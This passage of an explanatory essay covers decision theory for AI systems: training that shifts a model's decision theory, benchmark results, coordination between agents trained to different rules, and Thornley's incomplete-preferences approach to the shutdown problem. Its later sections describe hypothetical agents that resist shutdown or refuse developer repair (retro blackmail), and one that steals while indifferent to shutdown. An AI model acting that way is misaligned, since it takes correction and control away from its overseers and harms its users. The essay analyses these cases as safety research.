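A commenter who prefers functional theory thinks that functional theory would probably recommend defection in this setting too. That is plausible if the agent cares about its grade relative to the group, since that is zero both when everyone cooperates and when everyone defects. Kimi might then have shifted towards causal theory because the text it learned from associates defection with that theory. The experimenters also made the effect as easy as possible to observe. They expect the pressure to be weaker and noisier in more general multi-agent training,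 where a developer might also override it with other training. The result shows that such a shift can happen, but not how large it is in commercial models.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors score higher in every mixed group. In the two-player version of the predictor coordination problem, the result of the same method would depend on how the model already chose. Training would reinforce A if 12 to 15 of the 16 responses chose A, and B if only 1 to 11 did.

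### What language models answer

In December 2024, Oesterheld and several co-authors published a set of questions for measuring how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a blog post about models current in early 2026, they found that models more likely to one-box tended to be better at decision theory. These models also tended to score higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers.

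The set is now called DTBench. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists 537 multiple-choice questions in the current version, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capability, for example by asking what causal theory recommends in a given case, and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no official correct answer. Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. In August, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, so these questions no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

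Anthropic has also included decision theory in its system cards for new models. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses the results for Claude Opus 4.7, released earlier in 2026. In Anthropic's chart, models that understand decision theory better give more evidential answers, and the relationship is almost linear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, also contains a decision theory evaluation.

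Models may come to favour evidential theory as they understand the subject better, but the correlation could also arise if newer models learn from more text that defends one-boxing. The experiment with Kimi also shows that training can change a model's attitudes directly. The answers give little evidence of which alternative to causal theory a model prefers, because evidential and functional theory agree on nearly all the questions, as members of the DTBench team explain in comments on the post. The two theories disagree on a few, such as whether to pay a driver who has already rescued you from the desert because he predicted that you would pay.

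When asked directly, models often deny endorsing evidential theory, as Opus 4.7 did. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional theory as correct in 100 out of 100 samples during the experiment with Kimi.

### Naming a theory and following it

A model that names functional theory every time may still not choose as that theory recommends. The DTBench team looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential theory, excluding any that also tested more than its attitude to the theories. On 13 of them, evidential and functional theory give the same answer, so a preference for functional theory cannot explain the disagreement. One of these was a disguised version of the smoking lesion, and Opus 4.7 gave the answer that corresponds to not smoking. Functional theory recommends smoking, and so does evidential theory if the agent already knows about its own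 craving, because smoking then provides no further evidence of the lesion. By contrast, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that models generally choose to smoke in the standard version of the problem. They may recognise a famous puzzle and its usual answer without applying the same reasoning to an unfamiliar case.

Kimi's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Before its training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where many people favour cooperating with a twin, recommends irrational behaviour in this case, it said no in all 20 samples both before and after training.

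Answers also vary when the wording stays the same. On one question that mentions LessWrong, Kimi's answers favored causal theory in 12% of samples before training and 25% afterwards. Such variation affects what a model earns when a predictor reads its policy. In the predictor coordination problem, a model that chose A in 60% of samples would earn 6.28 on average, less than it would by always choosing A or always choosing B.

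No published description of these tests mentions a problem in which one theory permits several options that are not tied. DTBench classes an answer as agreeing with evidential theory only, causal theory only, both or neither. If a version of causal theory permits both A and B, either answer agrees with it, so the score does not show how the model picks between them.

A tester could learn more by raising B's payoff in steps and noting the payoff at which the model switches from A to B. A model that picks the option worth most if chosen would switch at 9, as would an evidential or functional reasoner. A model that compares margins would switch at 5, but so would one that treats the two forecasts as equally likely. The tester could tell these last two apart by using a predictor who is less reliable about B. If she wrongly forecast A in 30% of the cases where the agent chooses B, the model that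 compares margins would switch at 6, while the one that treats the forecasts as equally likely would still switch at 5.

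## Which decision policy to aim for in an AI system

A tester can learn how a model picks by finding the payoff at which it switches from A to B, but whether the developer should change that depends on the developer's aim. The developer could aim for a definite theory, a permissive theory with an explicit picking rule, the ex ante optimal plan, or a system that refers open choices to people. The developer could also state no aim and keep whatever training produces. Some arguments for these aims concern which choices are rational, and others concern whether people can foresee what the system will do and stop it if they need to.

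### Five aims

The best argument for a definite theory is that tests cannot cover every situation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit. Instead, it turned the tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A highly capable AI system may also meet situations its designers never imagined. Soares and Fallenstein argue that designers can be confident in its choices in those situations only if they understand in theory why its way of choosing is good.

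But a theory can recommend a definite plan and still give bad advice. Suppose an AI investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal, and she has read the investor's code and can predict perfectly what it will do. She sends it a letter asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and she predicts that it will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that it won't. Once the letter arrives, paying is proof that there is no scandal, so evidential theory recommends paying. But an investor that would pay gets the letter 99.6% of the time and loses $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses an average of $0.6 million.

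With a permissive theory, the developer doesn't have to claim that rationality requires A rather than B. She can adopt a picking rule because it is simple or easy to check, publish it, and change it later without changing her view of rationality. The objection is that she then relies on the rule for the decisions people wanted a theory to guide, and the rule can give bad results. For example, one rule is to take the ratifiable option that is worth most if chosen. This rule selects A in the predictor coordination problem, but it can switch to B because of a possible cancellation that should make no difference.

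Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the appeal of the ex ante optimal plan with another blackmail case. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both her and an AI investor at least $150 million unless the investor pays her $100 million within a day. She will release it only if she is quite sure the investor will pay. Once the virus is out, causal decision theory recommends paying. An investor that follows the ex ante optimal plan would refuse, and because the researcher foresees this, she never releases the virus.

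The drawback is that the investor loses $150 million instead of $100 million if she misjudges it and releases the virus anyway. Refusing is still the better plan if such mistakes happen less than two thirds of the time, but few owners would be happy to watch it carried out. The plan also depends on the agent's starting beliefs. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Abram Demski asks which starting beliefs an agent should use and whether realistic agents have any. A developer can't simply find them by inspecting a trained network.

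When a decision theory leaves a choice open, a system that refers it to people lets someone with a stake in the result decide, but this does not uncover a right answer that the theory missed. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that if the values of the options don't determine the rational choice, an AI assistant can't change that. It can help a person commit to one option, which may give her a new reason for it. Villiger also discusses how a recommendation system can make its predictions more accurate by changing people's preferences to match them. A system that asks people to choose could similarly influence their answers.

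Asking also takes time. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its own purpose and could cause accidents. Even when there is plenty of time, asking can leave the system worse off in the predictor coordination problem. If the predictor can only guess the person's answer at random, as with the coin toss, the system can expect less than it would by always choosing A. People could tell the system in advance what to choose in such cases, but that would amount to giving it a picking rule.

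Stating no aim avoids building a disputed theory into a product. In most everyday tasks, nobody has predicted the system's choice, and the main theories agree. But training will give the system a rule for picking between plans anyway, and that rule may depend on where the system started and what its grader compared. Later training can change the rule without anyone intending it. Stating no aim is reasonable for a system that works alone under supervision, but it is a poor choice for an agent that negotiates with other agents.

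### Leaving the system to find the right theory

A capable system could find and correct some flaws in its own way of choosing, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would not correct all of them, so the developer's choice of decision theory may still matter. For example, an agent that follows causal decision theory may be about to be copied and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. By its own theory, it should make itself a cooperator before the copying. Once the copy exists, the theory no longer recommends the change. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, the theory recommends adopting a disposition to one-box only before the predictor makes her forecast.

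The agent has the same preferences at both times but changes how it works out what would happen if it chose otherwise. Soares and Fallenstein call an agent's preferences, together with its way of evaluating alternatives, its *optimization target*. They argue that an intelligent agent has a reason to get better at hitting its present target but, by default, no reason to replace that target with a better one.

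The successor that causal theory recommends therefore responds well only to predictions made after the change. This leaves it vulnerable to a variant of the virus case that Soares and Fallenstein call *retro blackmail*. The researcher has a copy of the agent's original code, and the agent can modify itself before she decides whether to release the virus. If the original code leads the agent to make itself refuse to pay, she will foresee this and not release the virus. But the agent's present choice can't affect what she finds in the old code. If she is going to release the virus anyway, the modification will raise the agent's loss from $100 million to $150 million. In one version of the case, the agent would pay $49 million to avoid the modification. Such a system would resist a repair that its developers had good reason to make.

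Developers could instead ask the system to work out which decision theory people would want if they had more time to think. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a possible fallback if powerful systems arrive before decision theory is ready. Developers would still have to trust the system with one important decision, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that present decision theory is good enough even for that.

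Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, has argued online for learning how to solve philosophical problems before trying to solve decision theory, because he thinks the first is easier. He compares this to factoring a large number, where it is better to look for an algorithm than to start trying factors by hand. Someone asked him how we could trust an AI to remove the flaws from its decision theory if we couldn't verify that the theory had none. Dai answered that nobody can verify this, because there is no formal definition of such a flaw, and any definition might itself be flawed.

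He guesses that errors of method are easier to recover from. People may have started close enough to the correct way of doing philosophy to be led to it, even though they don't seem to have started close enough to the correct decision theory. He may be right, but retro blackmail suggests that a system could discover a better decision theory through good philosophy and still decline to adopt it, because the change is a loss by the standards of its present theory.

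Even the researchers most committed to finding the right theory had not agreed on one that a developer could use. Soares later developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky. In the exchange between MIRI and Open Philanthropy, Rob Bensinger quotes Soares as saying that he and Dai still disagree about how to reason about what would happen if the agent's algorithm gave a different output. Dai hopes to use evidential conditioning, while the 2017 paper emphasises causal diagrams. Scott Garrabrant partly believes that evidential reasoning about plans is correct for an ideal reasoner, but he warns that a limited agent that pretends to be ideal can end in catastrophe. Demski thinks it is reasonable to believe that updatelessness cannot be made to work.

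### When two systems follow different rules

Suppose two companies train agents separately, and the agents meet in the two-player version of the predictor coordination problem. The first agent was trained for payoff dominance and chooses A, while the second was trained for risk dominance and chooses B. The first gets 0 and the second gets 7. Each agent chooses correctly by its own rule, and either rule would have led to an equilibrium if both agents had followed it. The first agent would have received 7 more if it had used the second's rule, or the second would have received 3 more if it had used the first's.

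Neither company could have found the best rule by studying the game alone. In a comment on Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, a reader observes that when players aim for different equilibria, the best strategy depends on who the other players are. On this view, games with several equilibria have no best player.

These two agents at least agree that the best outcome is for both to choose A. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that want different agreements. In one of its games, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If their choices differ, they get nothing.

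Two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky, and they get nothing if their choices differ. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Bach gives the larger total, while Stravinsky gives more to the worse-off player. A third principle, maximising the product of the two payoffs, favours tossing a fair coin that both players can see. The coin gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either fixed agreement. An agent trained to maximise the total will choose Bach, and one trained to help the worse-off player will choose Stravinsky, so two agents that were both trained to cooperate can still get nothing when they play each other.

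Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. It does not arise if the payoffs are 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, because every impartial principle then recommends the fair coin. Impartial principles can rule out some agreements in asymmetric games too. For example, none ranks payoffs of 1 and 11 above payoffs of 15 and 10. But they can leave several reasonable agreements, as in the first game.

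As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a *norm-adaptive* policy, which can follow different principles depending on how the other player has behaved. They made norm-adaptive versions of a learning algorithm that cooperates with the other player and punishes departures from cooperation, and report that these versions cooperated significantly more. But an agent that will accept several principles gives its partner a reason to hold out for the one that benefits the partner most. Stastny and colleagues consider this trade-off between cooperating widely and avoiding exploitation fundamental.

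### Improving a game without predicting its outcome

If the two companies' agents can make binding agreements, they can commit to choosing A. Neither can get more than 10, so neither has a reason to refuse. In Chicken, each driver may expect to win by daring while the other swerves. If both expect this, no single outcome is acceptable to both. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced *safe Pareto improvements* in 2022 for such cases. The players agree to change the game so that no possible outcome is worse for either of them and at least one is better, without agreeing on which outcome will occur.

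Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give the following example. The first player's payoff comes first.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

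In the original game, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and leaves her with nothing. She would never concede by default, since swerving always gives her more. Under the agreement, the players only declare "dare" or "swerve", and their declarations determine what they must then do. If the first declares "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives her 3 of the 8. If both declare "dare", they randomise between crashing and both swerving, so each gets −2 on average.

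Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the change does not affect which choice looks better, whatever a player believes about the other. The agreement leaves a crash painful because making it harmless would give both players more reason to dare. A player who was confident of getting 5 by daring can still expect 5, so she has no reason to refuse the agreement.

The agreement is safe only if the players can bind themselves, never choose strictly dominated options by default, and play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the last condition formally. This condition restricts which picking rules agents may use. Payoff dominance and risk dominance both meet it, because rescaling either player's payoffs leaves both rankings unchanged.

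An agent that compares one player's payoff with another's may play differently after payoffs are rescaled, even if the game's structure is unchanged. In an asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky, agreeing on Bach gives the players 4 and 1, agreeing on Stravinsky gives them 2 and 2, and a mismatch gives them 0 and 0. Both agreements are efficient, and a theorem of Sauerberg and Oesterheld implies that no safe improvement exists without payments between players. With payments, the players can raise the Stravinsky payoffs to 3 and 2 and the mismatch payoffs to 2 and 0, while leaving the Bach payoffs as they are. This halves the first player's payoffs and adds 2, and it leaves the second player's unchanged, so the game keeps its structure. But an agent that adds up the two players' payoffs prefers Bach by 5 to 4 in the original game and is indifferent between the two agreements in the new one.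 It may therefore play differently, so the improvement is no longer guaranteed.

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments with randomly generated games, allowing payments made improvements considerably more common and larger. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another approach, in which programs renegotiate if their default choices would lead to an inefficient outcome. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains that people who set the rules for interacting agents can use the idea too, because they can sometimes tell that one game will turn out better than another without knowing which equilibrium the players would reach in either.

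### Two agents that both choose in advance

An *updateless* agent chooses the plan that looks best given its starting beliefs and keeps to that plan whatever it observes. This gives it an advantage against an opponent that responds to what it sees. In Chicken, for example, the agent can commit to daring, and the opponent will swerve. When two updateless agents meet, each has to choose its plan without seeing the other's. Demski argues that they still have to select an equilibrium, even if both try to coordinate by choosing a good plan at the start.

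Each of two agents would like to commit first so that the other has to respond. To do so, it must decide quickly and with little information, even though choosing a whole plan is harder than choosing one act. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". An agent that ignores its observations also gives up the chance to learn from experience which equilibrium others are playing. The agents have no particular reason to start from the same beliefs, so they cannot count on choosing matching plans.

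An agent may not benefit from predicting others, even if its predictions are perfect. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, a human and an updateless agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human writes 9, trusting the agent to predict this. The agent does, and writes 1. The human therefore gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the human knows little about how the agent works.

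Demski still thinks it wise to be updateless about ordinary facts. He suggests agents might learn to behave this way from experience instead of starting with a fixed set of beliefs. Agents with similar experience may be more likely to have matching plans, but he isn't sure this would solve the coordination problem.

### Leaving choices open on purpose

A developer who settles every open choice has to give the system exact preferences, even about matters where she may be unsure or people may disagree. Some of those preferences could be dangerous, particularly a preference about whether people switch the system off.

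*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind a theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024. These include that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it plans by reasoning backward from its later choices. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the shutdown button stays unpressed will act to keep it unpressed, and one with the opposite preference will act to get it pressed. An agent with complete preferences is neutral only if it values the two prospects exactly equally, so any small improvement to one of them ends its neutrality.

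Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. An agent would have preferences between possible futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between futures of different lengths. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. Developers would give the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing futures of the same length, and would prevent it from remembering its earlier choices, so it could do well only by randomising. Thornley and his co-authors report that the method worked well with simple reinforcement learning agents, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that it would work with large models.

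An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would not be safe. Thornley argues that a competent agent would not choose this way, because in practice each of its acts leaves some chance of every possible running time. If it has no preference between running times, it should not give up anything it values to make one more likely, just as someone with no preference among ice cream flavours would not bribe the seller to bias a wheel that picks the flavour.

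Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips, and resisting shutdown would cost it one.

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each running time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both running times, so it allows shutdown even though people don't share its goal.

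The argument works only if resisting shutdown has a disadvantage that nothing else makes up for. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, since resistance uses time and energy that could go towards the agent's goals. One exception is an agent that builds its factory on top of the off switch because the site is convenient. Another is an agent that would take successful resistance as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make more paperclips if it resisted and survived. Thornley replies that a second off switch would solve the first case, and that in the second the agent would put very little effort into resisting.

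A more serious objection is that such an agent may be reckless. Suppose it can earn its user $1 by working, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or $2 by stealing, with a 99% chance. If it avoids early shutdown, it earns another $100 whichever it chose. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. But stealing earns $1 more than working if the agent is shut down early, and also $1 more if it isn't, so the agent steals. Thornley answers that people can shut it down and retrain it to avoid theft. This is a good answer for harms that people notice and can undo, but a weaker one for harms that are hidden or permanent.

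Critics of incomplete preferences also worry that an agent with them may make a series of trades and end up paying for something it could have had for free. They think the agent might fill in the missing preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and keeping to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but for his purposes it only matters that developers can train agents to do it.

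His proposal uses a gap in the agent's preferences to make its behaviour definite and safe once people are using it. Every option the agent then faces leaves every running time possible, so it can have complete preferences among those options. Under some further conditions, it maximises expected utility as if it could not affect when people shut it down.

Wang addresses real choices in which an agent's goals conflict and no exact rate of exchange between them is correct. A standard agent may give each goal a fixed weight, so that it always reaches a verdict. Or it may list every option that cannot be improved for one goal without a loss to another, but this list doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones. Wang suggests giving the agent several acceptable sets of weights and treating a choice as hard if different sets lead to different options. This resembles Bradley's committee of probability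 functions, with weights in place of probabilities, and a system could use it to decide when to ask someone.

An agent that recognises a hard choice still has to resolve it. People sometimes do this by deliberating until they come to care more about one goal. Wang thinks an AI agent would have to modify its own objectives to do the same, and that the trade-offs in allowing this are unclear. Picking arbitrarily leaves the agent's objectives unchanged, though it may seem an unworthy way to settle an important choice. If the agent changes its objectives, its developers may no longer know what it will do in other situations, including ones they have already tested.

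### Where rationality, safety and predictability conflict

Rationality concerns whether an agent chooses the best option given its beliefs and whether its choices fit together over time, while safety concerns whether it accepts shutdown and repair. Thornley accepts some loss of rationality for a gain in safety. His agent may give up an average of $97 by stealing instead of working, and it may keep to plans that some philosophers call irrational, but it does not accept a loss to stay switched on. In retro blackmail, by contrast, the agent is unsafe because resisting repair is rational by its own causal standard.

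Predictability is separate from both safety and rationality. If a theory permits both A and B, an agent that picks either one is rational, but its partners need to know which one it will pick. A published picking rule would have prevented the mismatch between the two companies' agents if the second company had been willing to respond to it. Publishing the rule can also help a blackmailer find an agent that pays, but it can protect an agent that refuses, since the blackmailer then has no reason to threaten it.

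That protection is hard to combine with human control. Suppose the AI investor always refuses to pay, but its owner can override it. The researcher now has to predict the owner, who may well pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. To keep the benefit of refusing, the owner would have to give up the override, and could then no longer correct the investor if the refusal turned out to be a mistake.
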